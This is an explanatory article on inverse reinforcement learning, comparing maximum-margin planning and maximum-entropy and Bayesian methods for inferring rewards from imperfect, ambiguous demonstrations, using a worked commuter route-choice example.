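# Maximum-margin and probabilistic methods for learning rewards from imperfect and ambiguous demonstrations

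## Why do demonstrations not settle what the reward is?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from recorded examples of what they do, called demonstrations. Researchers express the aim as a reward function, which gives a number to each thing the person might do, higher for what the person likes better. IRL reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible.

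Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is appealing because people can often do a task well without being able to write down its reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for driving well that correctly balances following distance, speed and lane changes, whereas recording a driver is easier. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the largest published application they know of, in which Google Maps fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its routes by 16 to 24 per cent. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Owain Evans and a co-author name Stuart Russell as the most notable proponent of a more ambitious use of IRL, as a way for AI systems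 to learn human values.

Demonstrations alone do not determine the reward, so the two main families of methods each need an extra principle for choosing one. Margin methods select a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than every alternative by a clear margin. Probabilistic methods assume that the demonstrator chooses noisily, picking better options more often than worse ones, and fit a probability model to the choices.

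### A commute with four routes

Route choice is a standard teaching example, simple enough to work through by hand. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for instance, uses an expert's routes through a city. A trip is a path z through a road network. A planner measures a few features of each stretch of road, and their totals along the path are its feature counts, f(z). *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled taxi drivers in Pittsburgh with 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The reward of a path is the weighted sum w·f(z), with one weight in w for each feature. A satnav finds the best path for a given w, and the inverse problem is to infer w from the paths that drivers chose.

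Here is an invented commute with two features, minutes and left turns (which cross oncoming traffic where cars drive on the right). The last column gives w·f(z) when each minute has weight −1 and each left turn has weight −2.

| Route | Minutes | Left turns | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City centre | 20 | 6 | −32 |
| Ring road | 24 | 2 | −28 |
| River road | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Ring road, missed exit | 28 | 6 | −40 |

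On the missed-exit path the driver passes the turning and circles the block, which adds four minutes and four left turns.

Suppose a driver takes the ring road every day, and the reward gives each minute a weight of −1 and each left turn a weight of −c. The ring road takes 24 minutes with 2 left turns, the city centre takes 20 minutes with 6, and the river road takes 30 minutes with none. The ring road has a higher reward than the city centre if 24 + 2c is less than 20 + 6c, so c must be above 1. It has a higher reward than the river road if 24 + 2c is less than 30, so c must be below 3. Any c between 1 and 3 explains the driver's choice perfectly, and more days of the same commute would not narrow that range.

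### Many rewards for one behaviour

That calculation assumed that the driver dislikes extra minutes. Without this assumption, the demonstrations constrain the reward even less. Multiplying w by any positive number does not change the ranking of the routes, so the scale of the reward is free. If every weight is zero, every route earns zero and ties for best, so the zero reward is consistent with taking the ring road, taking the river road or driving round the block.

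In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards that make a given behaviour optimal and called the size of this set "degeneracy". As a heuristic remedy, they chose the reward that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the others, and margin methods grew out of that idea. Fixing the reward's scale does not by itself remove the degenerate answers. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require the rewards of all state–action pairs (a situation together with a choice made in it) to be non-negative and to sum to one, which rules out a reward of zero everywhere but still allows one that is equal everywhere. In their setting, where every behaviour runs for ever, a constant reward is no better than zero at distinguishing one behaviour from another.

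Other substitute rewards are less obvious. Suppose a reward adds a bonus for entering a district and takes the same bonus back on leaving it. Over a whole trip the bonuses cancel, up to a constant that depends on where the trip starts and ends, so no driver would change route. In the general form, given by Rawat and Rust, every state has an arbitrary number, and the reward of each step goes up by the (discounted) number of the state it leads to and down by the number of the state it leaves. This is called potential-based shaping. It leaves the behaviour of noisy choosers unchanged as well as that of perfect ones, and no amount of data from the same road network can detect it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

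All of this is reward ambiguity: many rewards fit one behaviour.

### Many behaviours for one set of feature counts

Abbeel and Ng avoided the problem of reward ambiguity by not trying to recover the true reward. They assumed the reward is w·f, a weighted sum of features, so two ways of driving with the same average feature counts earn the same average reward whatever the weights w are. If the average counts differ by at most ε in Euclidean distance and w has length at most one, the average rewards differ by at most ε. A learner that closely matches the demonstrator's counts therefore does about as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's own unknown reward.

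The algorithm starts from a randomly chosen policy, a rule that picks an action in every situation. At each step, it finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin, plans the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the widest margin falls below ε. Some mixture of the collected policies then comes within ε of the demonstrator's counts, and the learner can follow it by drawing one policy at random at the start of each trip. The number of demonstrations that suffices grows a little faster than the number of features and does not depend on the size of the network.

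Now suppose the commuter misses the exit one day in four, so that the average trip has 25 minutes and 3 left turns. If the algorithm starts from the city centre, the weights that best separate (25, 3) from (20, 6) reward the driver for spending more minutes in the car and making fewer left turns. The best path for those weights is the river road. Half city centre and half river road averages exactly (25, 3), so the algorithm stops there. If it starts from the ring road instead, the next path it finds is the missed exit, and the mixture is three parts ring road to one part missed exit, which is what the driver did. Both mixtures have the same averages, so they earn the same reward under any weights, including −31 with the weights in the table. Any blend of the two also matches the driver's averages.

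The behaviour is ambiguous too, because many distributions over paths fit the same feature counts. Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching procedure returns one particular mixture, so Ziebart and colleagues slightly overstated their objection that feature matching has no method for resolving this ambiguity. But the mixture it returns can depend on the random start, as it does here, and nothing in the demonstrations favours that mixture. This ambiguity arises mostly with imperfect drivers. For the commuter who never misses the exit, the counts (24, 2) lie at a corner of the set of achievable averages, and only the ring road produces them.

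Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their theory does not guarantee sensible reward weights. In a driving simulator, one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. The algorithm imitated all five recognisably, though the experimenters picked the policy by inspection from a series of candidates. Two of the demonstrations had the same collision count, 0.06 on the paper's scale. In one the driver swerved back on to the road to hit cars, while in the other he kept to the middle lane and hit whatever was there. The learned weights on collisions were 0.108 and 0.009 respectively, which is about right for both styles.

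### Drivers who are not optimal

Demonstrations would be ambiguous even if every demonstrator were perfect. Suboptimality is a separate problem, in which a demonstration is not the best available behaviour under the demonstrator's own reward. The literature often does not separate the two, and Ziebart and colleagues move from one to the other within a paragraph. Abbeel and Ng allowed for suboptimality from the start, describing the expert as "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to optimise its reward.

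Too many rewards fit the perfect commuter's driving, but the commuter who misses exits poses a different problem. A reward that makes this record strictly optimal would have to make the ring road and the missed exit tie for best, ahead of both other routes. The only solution to the resulting inequalities is the zero reward. Any useful reward therefore has to count some of the driving as a mistake, which requires an assumption about what kind of mistake it was.

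The same recorded trip, 28 minutes with six left turns, could come about in at least three ways. The driver may have slipped, by missing the sign. Slips are rare and scattered, so with enough trips they count for little against the usual route. Or the driver may have a habit, perhaps from learning the route before the new exit opened. *Analysis of the Conflict between Car Commuter's Route Choice Habitual Behavior and Traffic Information Search Behavior* (2022) relies on the psychological finding that a choice repeated often in a stable setting becomes automatic and no longer involves deliberation. Because a habit recurs, recording more trips does not average it out. Or the driver may prefer this route because it passes a bakery. In that case the driver made no mistake, and the route looks poor only because the model includes minutes and left turns but not the bakery.

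Slips differ from habits and missing features in the record because they do not recur in a pattern. A habit and a missing feature both recur and leave the same recorded path, so collecting more trips does not help to tell them apart. More trips may make things worse because, as Kim and colleagues point out, maximum-likelihood fitting tends to give higher reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, whether or not they should have done it.

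Most real trips depart from the simplest model, in which drivers take the fastest route. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, put GPS devices in the cars of volunteers in Minneapolis–St. Paul and compared their routes with the fastest ones. About 34 per cent of all trips followed the fastest route exactly, but only 13.5 per cent of commutes did. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* (2018) found that about 28 per cent of routes matched the fastest path exactly. Lima (2016), in a talk on GPS traces of private cars, reported that a driver's favourite route is not optimal 53 per cent of the time, and listed regular biases that others had found, including preferences for routes that head south and routes that start off straight.

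These figures probably overstate how badly people drive. The first two are based on travel time alone, which is a reward with one feature. The losses were also small: in Minneapolis–St. Paul about half of all trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90 per cent took less than five minutes longer. Zhu and Levinson suggest that some drivers made stops the GPS record didn't show, such as dropping off a child or getting coffee, or liked the road for some other reason. Earlier research had also found that people systematically misjudge travel time. We cannot tell from the data how much of the gap is error and how much is a missing feature.

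Imperfect demonstrations can still narrow down the reward if we know roughly how imperfect they are. In the invented commute, missing the exit is worse for the driver than taking the ring road by the equivalent of 4 + 4c minutes. If we knew that the driver never loses more than the equivalent of 12 minutes, we could conclude that c is at most 2, which halves the earlier range of 1 to 3. Kim and colleagues' method uses a stated bound on how far each demonstrator falls short. Each bound rules out some rewards, so adding demonstrators can shrink the set of remaining rewards but never enlarge it. The method depends on someone supplying these bounds.

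### What the learned reward is for

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the learned reward is used for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows formally that ambiguity does no harm when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the application.

Margin methods, including maximum margin planning (Ratliff and colleagues, 2006), mainly need to produce a plan, so they only have to find some reward that makes the demonstrated path the best one. On the old commute, the ring road is the best route whether c = 1.5 or c = 2.5, so these methods don't need to determine which value is right. They do need to rule out the zero reward, under which every path is equally good.

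Maximum entropy IRL, the probabilistic method that Ziebart and colleagues introduced, must also forecast behaviour by giving the probability that the driver will take a particular street. They wanted these forecasts for uses such as warning a driver of trouble ahead without asking for the destination, or heating a house before the owner gets home. Behaviour ambiguity is a serious problem for these forecasts. The mixture of city centre and river road earns exactly the right reward, but it gives no probability to the ring road, which the driver takes three days in four.

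Users of both families also want a reward they can reuse elsewhere, which is the hardest thing to supply. Suppose the commuter moves to a town with two routes to work, one that takes 20 minutes with three left turns and one that takes 24 minutes with one. With c = 1.5 the shorter route is better, and with c = 2.5 the longer one is. A method that returns a single w will pick one of them without indicating that the old commute didn't determine which is better. Bayesian IRL, which returns a probability distribution over rewards, would at least show that plausible rewards disagree about the route.

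Skalse and colleagues prove that the ambiguity is worse when rewards can depend on the outcome of an action. Suppose a bridge jams on half of all mornings, and drivers must decide whether to take it before they know if it is jammed. A reward of −30 for a jammed crossing and −10 for a clear one averages −20, and so does the reverse, so we cannot tell the two rewards apart from the drivers' choices. If roadworks then cut the jams to one morning in ten, the averages become −12 and −28. In general, wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can have any average value. Rewards that depend only on the place and the action avoid this problem, but potential-based shaping still leaves them ambiguous.

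Watching the same person under different conditions does help. Cao and colleagues proved that, if people choose noisily, observing them in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. Records of the same drivers from before and after the roadworks would provide such data.

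## How does a margin method choose a reward?

The commuter's daily choice of the ring road fits any c between 1 and 3, where c is the number of extra minutes the commuter would accept to avoid one left turn. A margin method picks one value from that range by requiring the ring road to beat every other route by a margin, which is larger for routes that differ more from the ring road.

The standard margin method is maximum margin planning (MMP), which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich introduced for outdoor robots in *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006). Such robots often plan paths on a map that assigns a cost to each location. Engineers used to set these costs by hand, watching the robot and adjusting them until it moved as they wanted. MMP learns the costs, or equivalently the rewards, from a path that the engineer demonstrates.

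### The margin

Call the demonstrated path d. Every alternative path z gets a task loss, loss(z), which is zero for the demonstration itself and grows as the path departs from it. MMP looks for weights w such that, for every path z with the same start and end,

w·f(d) ≥ w·f(z) + loss(z).

The simplest task loss for paths counts the places that z visits and the demonstrator did not. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this count, so that a path running close beside the demonstration has only a small loss. They also suggest raising the loss on places known to be bad choices, which forces the learned reward to favor paths that stay well away from them.

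In the commute example, suppose the city centre route and the river road each use four stretches of road that the ring road route doesn't, and the missed exit uses two. The ring road then has to score at least 4 higher than each of the first two routes and at least 2 higher than the missed exit. The weights in the earlier table, −1 per minute and −2 per left turn, make the ring road the best route but fail this test, because they put it only 2 ahead of the river road. They do put it far enough ahead of the other two, by 4 for the city centre and 12 for the missed exit.

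### Why the weights have to stay small

As it stands, the condition is too easy to meet. Doubling both weights doubles every lead, so the ring road is now 4 ahead of the river road and all the margins hold, but the routes still rank as before. As Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell point out in *Learning to Search*, scaling up w can turn even a tiny lead into one of any size. The margin is therefore meaningful only if the size of w is limited, so MMP looks for the smallest w that meets the margins, measuring size by the ordinary length of the vector, ‖w‖.

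For several values of c, these are the smallest weights that meet all the margins on the commute:

| c | Weight per minute | Weight per left turn | Length of w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | −5 | −6 | 7.8 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −3 | 3.6 |
| 1.67 | −1.5 | −2.5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | 4.5 |
| 2.5 | −4 | −10 | 10.8 |
| 2.9 | −20 | −58 | 61.4 |

MMP picks c = 5/3, or about 1.67. When c is close to 1 the ring road barely beats the city centre, and when c is close to 3 it barely beats the river road, so the weights have to be huge to stretch that lead to 4. Keeping w short pushes the answer away from both ends of the range. (Where exactly it lands depends on the task loss and on the units of the features, so timing the trips in seconds would give a different c.)

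Inverse optimisation, a neighbouring field, has reached almost the same rule through geometry. Zattoni Scroccaro, Atasoy and Mohajerin Esfahani (2023), in *Learning in Inverse Optimization*, study problems such as learning what experienced delivery drivers care about from the routes they choose. They propose choosing the weights furthest in angle from the edge of the set that fits the data, arguing that this choice is robust to noise. For the commuter, their rule gives a c of about 1.62. They also show that their loss function for inconsistent data matches, in special cases, that of the structured support vector machine, the general machine-learning method that MMP applies to planning.

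### Slack and the hinge loss

Real demonstrations rarely allow every margin to hold, and those of the commuter who sometimes misses the exit certainly don't. MMP therefore gives each demonstration a slack variable s, a penalised allowance by which it may miss its required margin:

w·f(d) + s ≥ w·f(z) + loss(z) for every path z.

The method then minimises the average slack plus (λ/2)‖w‖². The constant λ (lambda) sets how much weight the length of w gets relative to missed margins. Slack lets the method return a reward even when the demonstrations are poor, though it may not be a good one.

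Since slack is penalised, the minimisation makes each slack variable only as large as it has to be. That is the amount by which the strongest alternative, with its task loss added, exceeds the demonstration:

s = max over z of [w·f(z) + loss(z)] − w·f(d).

This quantity is the structured hinge loss. It can't be negative, because the demonstration is itself one of the paths and its own task loss is zero. Putting the formula in place of the slack variables leaves a single function of w to minimise, with no constraints:

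average over demonstrations of { max over z of [w·f(z) + loss(z)] − w·f(d) } + (λ/2)‖w‖².

For the commuter who never misses the exit, the weights −1 and −2 give the river road a reward of −30 plus a task loss of 4, or −26, against the ring road's −28, so the hinge loss is 2. The weights −1.5 and −2.5 reduce it to zero. Under the zero reward every route earns nothing, so the hinge loss is 4, the largest task loss of any route. MMP therefore still allows the zero reward, which fits any behaviour, but gives it a high hinge loss. With λ = 0.1, the function comes to 4 for the zero reward, 2.25 for the weights −1 and −2, and 0.43 for −1.5 and −2.5, which is the minimum. If λ is above about 0.47, the minimum moves to shorter weights that do not meet the full margin.

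### The learning loop

A city has far too many possible paths for anyone to check the margins one by one. But only the strongest alternative matters, and an ordinary route planner can find it. The task loss adds up along a path stretch by stretch, just as the reward does, so the learner can add the loss to the map before planning. This is called loss-augmented planning. Each round of learning goes as follows:

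1. Use the current weights to compute the reward of every stretch of road.
2. Add the task loss to each stretch that is not on the demonstrated path.
3. Run a planner such as A*, a standard search algorithm for shortest paths, to find the best path p on the altered map.
4. Shift the weights by a small step α in the direction of f(d) − f(p) − λw.

Suppose that learning starts from weights of −1 and −2 with a step of 0.05, and that λ is small enough to ignore for now. An ordinary planner would return the ring road, which is the demonstrated route, so the weights would not change. With the task losses added, the ring road scores −28, the city centre −28, the missed exit −38 and the river road −26, so the planner returns the river road. It takes 6 more minutes than the ring road and has 2 fewer left turns, so f(d) − f(p) is (−6, 2). One step changes the weights by (−0.3, 0.1), to −1.3 and −1.9.

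The ring road is now 4 ahead of the river road, as required, but its lead over the city centre has dropped from 4 to 2.4. The next round therefore returns the city centre, and the weights move to −1.1 and −2.1. The weights keep moving back and forth as the loop corrects for one route and then the other, growing a little each time, and reach −1.5 and −2.5 after ten rounds. All the margins hold there, so the loop stops. Without the λ term, it would stop at whichever weights first met the margins, which in this case happen to be the shortest as well. The λ term pulls w slightly towards zero in every round, so learning heads for the shortest weights wherever it starts.

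The swings happen because the function's slope changes abruptly wherever the strongest alternative switches from one path to another. The function is still convex, so it has no false minima. Ratliff and colleagues proved that a small constant step quickly brings the weights near the minimum, and that a step proportional to 1/t in round t reaches the minimum itself, but more slowly.

MMP needs only one planner call per demonstration in each round, so it takes little compute even on large maps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes it as inherently more scalable than the other classic methods for this reason. A* needs every step to have a negative reward, since otherwise a path could collect unlimited reward by going round in circles. Ratliff and colleagues' algorithm can therefore move the weights back after each update to a region where the rewards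 stay negative. The Google Maps experiments used a fixed bias just larger than the margin, presumably for the same purpose.

The loop would also run without the added loss, so Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2007) tested whether the loss helps. In *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction*, they compared their loop with the perceptron, an older algorithm that does the same thing without the added loss, on reading characters in scanned words. Both learned from 600 examples and were scored on 5,500 others. The perceptron overfitted very quickly, and the loop with the added loss did noticeably better on the new examples.

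### What MMP guarantees

The user cares about the task loss of the path that the planner returns with no loss added to the map. MMP instead minimises the hinge loss, which is an upper bound on that task loss. The planner returns the best path under w, so that path earns at least as much as the demonstration. Adding its task loss therefore puts it ahead of the demonstration by at least that loss. The hinge loss is the largest such lead over all paths, so it can't be smaller than the returned path's task loss. The bound can be loose. With the weights −1 and −2, the hinge loss is 2, although the planner already returns the ring road, whose task loss is zero.

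The method also has guarantees for learning from trips that arrive one at a time. For each trip, the learner plans a path, sees the path the driver took and then updates the weights. The 2006 paper assumes that a single w would have met every margin on every trip. Under that assumption, the total task loss over n trips grows no faster than √(n(1 + ln n)), so the average per trip falls towards zero. Between 100 and 10,000 trips, the bound on the average shrinks about sevenfold. The bound does not depend on the size of the map because the margin scales with the task loss. If every wrong path needed the same margin, the guarantee would be much weaker and would get worse as the map grew.

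That assumption fails for the commuter who sometimes misses the exit. The 2007 paper drops it and bounds the total task loss by the total hinge loss of the best fixed w plus a term that grows at the same slow rate. For an inconsistent driver, the bound on the average task loss therefore levels off at the average hinge loss of the best w, which may be well above zero.

All of these bounds concern how far the planner's path is from the demonstrated one. They don't guarantee that w is close to the driver's real preferences, and they hold even if the driver has none. Ratliff and colleagues (2006) call MMP "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function" (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of a decision problem). The planner produces coherent paths, and the weights are set to make those paths look like the driver's. In the worked example, a driver whose true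 c is 2 would take the ring road every day, and MMP would still end at 5/3, even though learning started at 2.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee concerns the demonstrator's own reward, but it depends on matching the demonstrator's feature counts. *Learning to Search* argues that on real problems there is almost never an optimal policy that matches them, because human experts are rarely optimal and don't really act in the simplified world that the planner uses.

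### MMP on real maps

MMP can learn one set of weights from demonstrations on many maps, with different start and end points, and apply them to a new map. In the 2006 experiments, training on a single path drawn along a road on a satellite image was enough to make the planner follow roads in a region it had not trained on. When the training path stayed in the trees instead, the planner also stayed in the trees in the new region.

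Ratliff and colleagues also tried two alternatives to MMP on laser scans of terrain. One was a classifier that predicted the next step from the robot's surroundings. It typically chose the right step 70 to 85 per cent of the time, but the resulting paths were poor. Copying actions directly has this known weakness because, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains, small errors add up and take the learner into situations that the expert never demonstrated. The other was a cost map fitted to regions that a trainer had labelled as low, medium or high cost. The map looked right but produced significantly worse paths than MMP, even though the trainer had already seen MMP's maps. Because the team built both alternatives itself, the comparison mainly shows the value of training through the planner, not how MMP compares with other ways of learning a reward.

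LEARCH (from "learning to search"), published in 2009, is the nonlinear version of MMP, for cases where no weighted sum of the available features describes the behaviour well. In a test whose only features were smoothed greyscale satellite images, linear MMP learned a map with so little variation that the planner took the shortest path, while a version of LEARCH that exponentiates the weighted sum reproduced the expert's behaviour. Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle, used LEARCH maps for more than 600 km of monitored autonomous driving.

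## How do probabilistic methods choose a reward?

Probabilistic methods replace the margin with a probability for every route, which depends on the route's reward. They favour the weights that make the recorded trips likely. Maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt) returns the single best weight vector w, while Bayesian IRL returns a distribution over rewards.

### The least committed forecast

The commuter who misses the exit one day in four averages 25 minutes and 3 left turns, and many mixtures of the four routes have the same averages. To choose among them, Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy, which E. T. Jaynes put forward in 1957. The principle is to take, from all the distributions that fit what is known, the one with the highest entropy,

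H = −Σ P(z) log P(z).

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one route is certain, and with four routes it peaks at log 4, or about 1.39, when all of them are equally likely. These three forecasts all average 25 minutes and 3 left turns:

| Route | Driver's actual habits | City–river mixture | Maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City centre | 0% | 50% | 26.6% |
| Ring road | 75% | 0% | 35.1% |
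| River road | 0% | 50% | 26.6% |
| Ring road, missed exit | 25% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Entropy | 0.56 | 0.69 | 1.32 |

The maximum entropy forecast matches the driver's actual habits poorly because the method uses only the averages. On a real map, it would be hard to use the frequency of each route instead, because few whole routes recur often enough to measure how often a driver takes them.

The principle can also be justified in terms of betting against an opponent. A forecast's log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the route the driver took. Among forecasts based only on the averages, the maximum entropy forecast has the smallest worst-case log loss. Here its average loss is 1.32 whichever mixture the driver follows, provided the averages are right. The city–river mixture would have an infinite loss on this driver because it gives the ring road zero probability.

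### Where the reward comes from

So far there are no weights in the calculation. They appear when we solve for the highest-entropy distribution, as multipliers that enforce the constraints. Let f̄ be the demonstrated average feature counts. Attach a vector w to the requirement that the forecast match f̄, and a number μ to the requirement that the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to maximise is then

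−Σ P(z) log P(z) + w·(Σ P(z) f(z) − f̄) + μ(Σ P(z) − 1).

Setting its derivative with respect to P(z) to zero gives log P(z) = w·f(z) + μ − 1, so each path's probability is proportional to exp(w·f(z)). Dividing by the total over all paths gives the MaxEnt formula:

P(z) = exp(w·f(z)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(w·f(z)).

The total Z is the partition function. Two paths with the same reward have the same probability, and each extra unit of reward makes a path e (about 2.7) times as likely.

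With weights of −1 per minute and −2 per left turn, MaxEnt gives the ring road a probability of 87 per cent, the river road 12 per cent, the city centre under 2 per cent and the missed exit almost nothing. Doubling both weights raises the ring road to 98 per cent. Margin methods have to limit the length of w, but in MaxEnt it measures how reliably the driver picks the better route. Other writers keep the reward's scale fixed and put the reliability in a separate parameter, beta. The assumption that people choose better options exponentially more often is called noisy rationality.

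For the commuter who misses the exit, the fitted weights are about −0.10 per minute and −0.17 per left turn. Their ratio, c, is 5/3, the same as MMP's answer for the driver who never misses it. The match is partly luck, because any mixture of these four routes that matches the averages gives the city centre and the river road equal probability, and so equal reward. The weights are very small, so the formula fits the commuter as an erratic driver. The missed exit has as many left turns as the city centre and takes eight minutes longer, so any weights that penalise minutes make the city centre more likely. The formula can therefore give the missed exit a 12 per cent chance only by giving the city centre a higher one, although the driver never goes there.

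Still, a planner that chooses the best route under these weights takes the ring road every day. This earns −28 under the weights in the original table, compared with the driver's average of −31.

### Fitting the weights

Finding the multipliers turns out to be the same problem as maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing parameters that make the data as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is

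L(w) = w·f̄ − log Z.

The slope of log Z with respect to w is the average feature count that the model itself predicts, so the gradient of L is

f̄ − Σ P(z) f(z),

observed counts minus expected counts. It is zero exactly when the two match, which is the constraint that the entropy problem began with.

If the commuter's weights start at −1 and −2, the model predicts an average of 24.64 minutes and 1.83 left turns, against the observed 25 and 3. The gradient is the observed values minus the predicted ones, (0.36, 1.17), and a step of 0.05 moves the weights to about −0.98 and −1.94. Further steps shrink them towards −0.10 and −0.17. MMP's update is f(d) − f(p), where p is the strongest rival path. The MaxEnt update has the same form, but uses the model's average over all paths in place of f(p).

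When each action has only one possible outcome, every local maximum of L is also a global maximum, so gradient methods reach the best w from any starting point. Because the fitted model matches the demonstrator's counts, Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies to a learner that samples its routes from the model. The number of trips needed to estimate the counts well grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas Ziebart and colleagues note that the techniques behind margin methods scale linearly.

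No finite w is best for the commuter who never misses the exit. Only the ring road has the counts (24, 2), so matching them exactly would require giving it probability 1, but the formula gives every route some probability as long as the weights are finite. Larger weights therefore always fit better. The usual remedy is to penalize large weights, which is equivalent to letting the model miss the observed averages by a small amount.

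### Adding up every path

Both Z and the expected counts are sums over all paths, and a road network has far too many to list. Twenty forks in a row, each with two roads that rejoin, give more than a million routes from only 40 stretches of road. Two passes over the network compute both sums without listing the paths.

In a small example network, routes 1 and 2 from A to B share a first stretch and then split at a fork, while route 3 follows its own road. The shared stretch and the two branches each have a reward of −1, and route 3 has a reward of −2, so every route totals −2.

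1. The backward pass starts at the destination, with Z(B) = 1. At every other junction, Z is the sum, over the roads leading out, of exp(reward of the road) times the Z of the junction it leads to. The fork gets 2/e, or 0.74. A gets 0.27 for the shared stretch plus 0.14 for route 3, or 0.41 in all.
2. Each road's share of its junction's Z is the probability that the driver takes it. At A, the shared stretch gets two thirds and route 3 gets one third. At the fork, each branch gets half.
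3. The forward pass starts with probability 1 at A and sends it along the roads in these proportions. Each route ends up with one third.
4. Multiplying each road's probability by its features, and adding up, gives the expected counts for the gradient.

Loops can make the sum grow without limit. If a driver can return to the same junction around any of three blocks, each with a reward of −1, every further lap triples the number of routes and divides the weight of each by e. Their combined weight therefore grows by about 10 per cent per lap, even though every reward is negative. The 2008 algorithm stops after a large fixed number of steps. For their taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues also limited the sum to a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which made the computation faster and excluded most loops.

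### A distribution over rewards

MaxEnt handles uncertainty about routes, but it still returns a single w. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) had already proposed giving every plausible reward a probability. The method needs a prior, which gives how plausible each reward is before anyone watches the driver, and a likelihood, which gives how probable the recorded choices are under each reward. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior, or updated distribution over rewards, is proportional to the product of the two.

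For the likelihood, they score each possible action a in a situation s by its optimal action value, Q*(s, a): the total reward from taking a now and acting perfectly afterwards. The probability of choosing a is proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where α, like beta, is the confidence that the demonstrator picks good actions. (In their posterior formula, the sum over the available actions that should divide this quantity disappears into a constant, although it depends on the reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, write the model with the sum in place, and the example below does the same.)

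Suppose that the perfect commuter makes one choice among the four routes each morning, that a minute has weight −1, and that α is 1. Give four values of c, the weight on a left turn, equal prior probability:

| c | Chance of taking the ring road | Before any trips | After one ring-road trip | After five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12% | 25% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 25% | 43% | 67% |
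| 2.5 | 73% | 25% | 37% | 33% |
| 3.5 | 27% | 25% | 14% | 0.2% |

A week of trips nearly rules out values outside the range from 1 to 3. It also separates 1.5 from 2.5, which no number of trips could do if we assumed a perfect driver. The extra information comes from the noise assumption, because with c = 2.5 the river road is a close second, and a driver with α = 1 should take it now and then. If α is 10, the driver almost never makes a mistake, and after five trips 1.5 and 2.5 each have a probability of almost exactly half. How much the posterior narrows therefore depends heavily on α, which the analyst has to supply.

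Probabilistic methods also require choosing a prior over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a prior peaked at zero when most situations probably carry no reward, and one with peaks at both ends for planning problems in which a few goals carry nearly all the reward. For simulated adventure games, they used a prior under which neighbouring situations tend to have similar rewards. They reasoned that once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. They also prove that Ng and Russell's 2000 method is a special case of their own. When the demonstrator's full policy is known and optimal, that method returns the most probable reward under a prior peaked at zero.

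A planner can act on the posterior by using its average reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the average reward has the smallest expected loss over the posterior. They prefer the average to the single most probable reward because the posterior often has several peaks. In the commuter's new town, the shorter of the two routes is better if c is below 2. The posterior average after five trips is about 1.83, so the planner takes the shorter route, though under the posterior this choice has a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

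Nobody can compute such an average exactly for a large problem, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, estimates it by sampling. PolicyWalk keeps a current reward and repeatedly proposes a small change to it. It always accepts a change that raises the posterior probability, and it accepts a change that lowers it with a probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the old one. The rewards it visits form a sample from the posterior. Each proposal would normally require solving the planning problem again, but PolicyWalk avoids most of that work by keeping the current best policy and updating it only when the change in reward makes some other action better.

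Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk converges quickly under a uniform prior if the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to the number of states. They say this is no real restriction because rewards can be scaled up again afterwards. Scaling leaves the best policy unchanged but changes the likelihood. With tiny rewards and a fixed α, the demonstrations can shift the odds between two rewards by no more than a constant factor, so the theorem covers only cases where the demonstrations have fairly little influence on the posterior.

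They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of imperfect demonstrator: one that stopped learning shortly before reaching the best policy, and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Bayesian IRL came closer than Ng and Russell's method to both the true reward and the best achievable behaviour. Large problems remained difficult, however, and Gleave and Toyer (2022) wrote in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that researchers had still demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple settings.

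### Label bias

The choice of likelihood changes the probability of each route in the three-route network. All three routes have the same reward, so MaxEnt gives each a probability of one third. Under the action-based model that Ramachandran and Amir use, a driver at A compares two roads, the shared stretch and route 3. The best trip by either road earns −2, so each road gets 50 per cent. The shared stretch then forks into routes 1 and 2, which get 25 per cent each.

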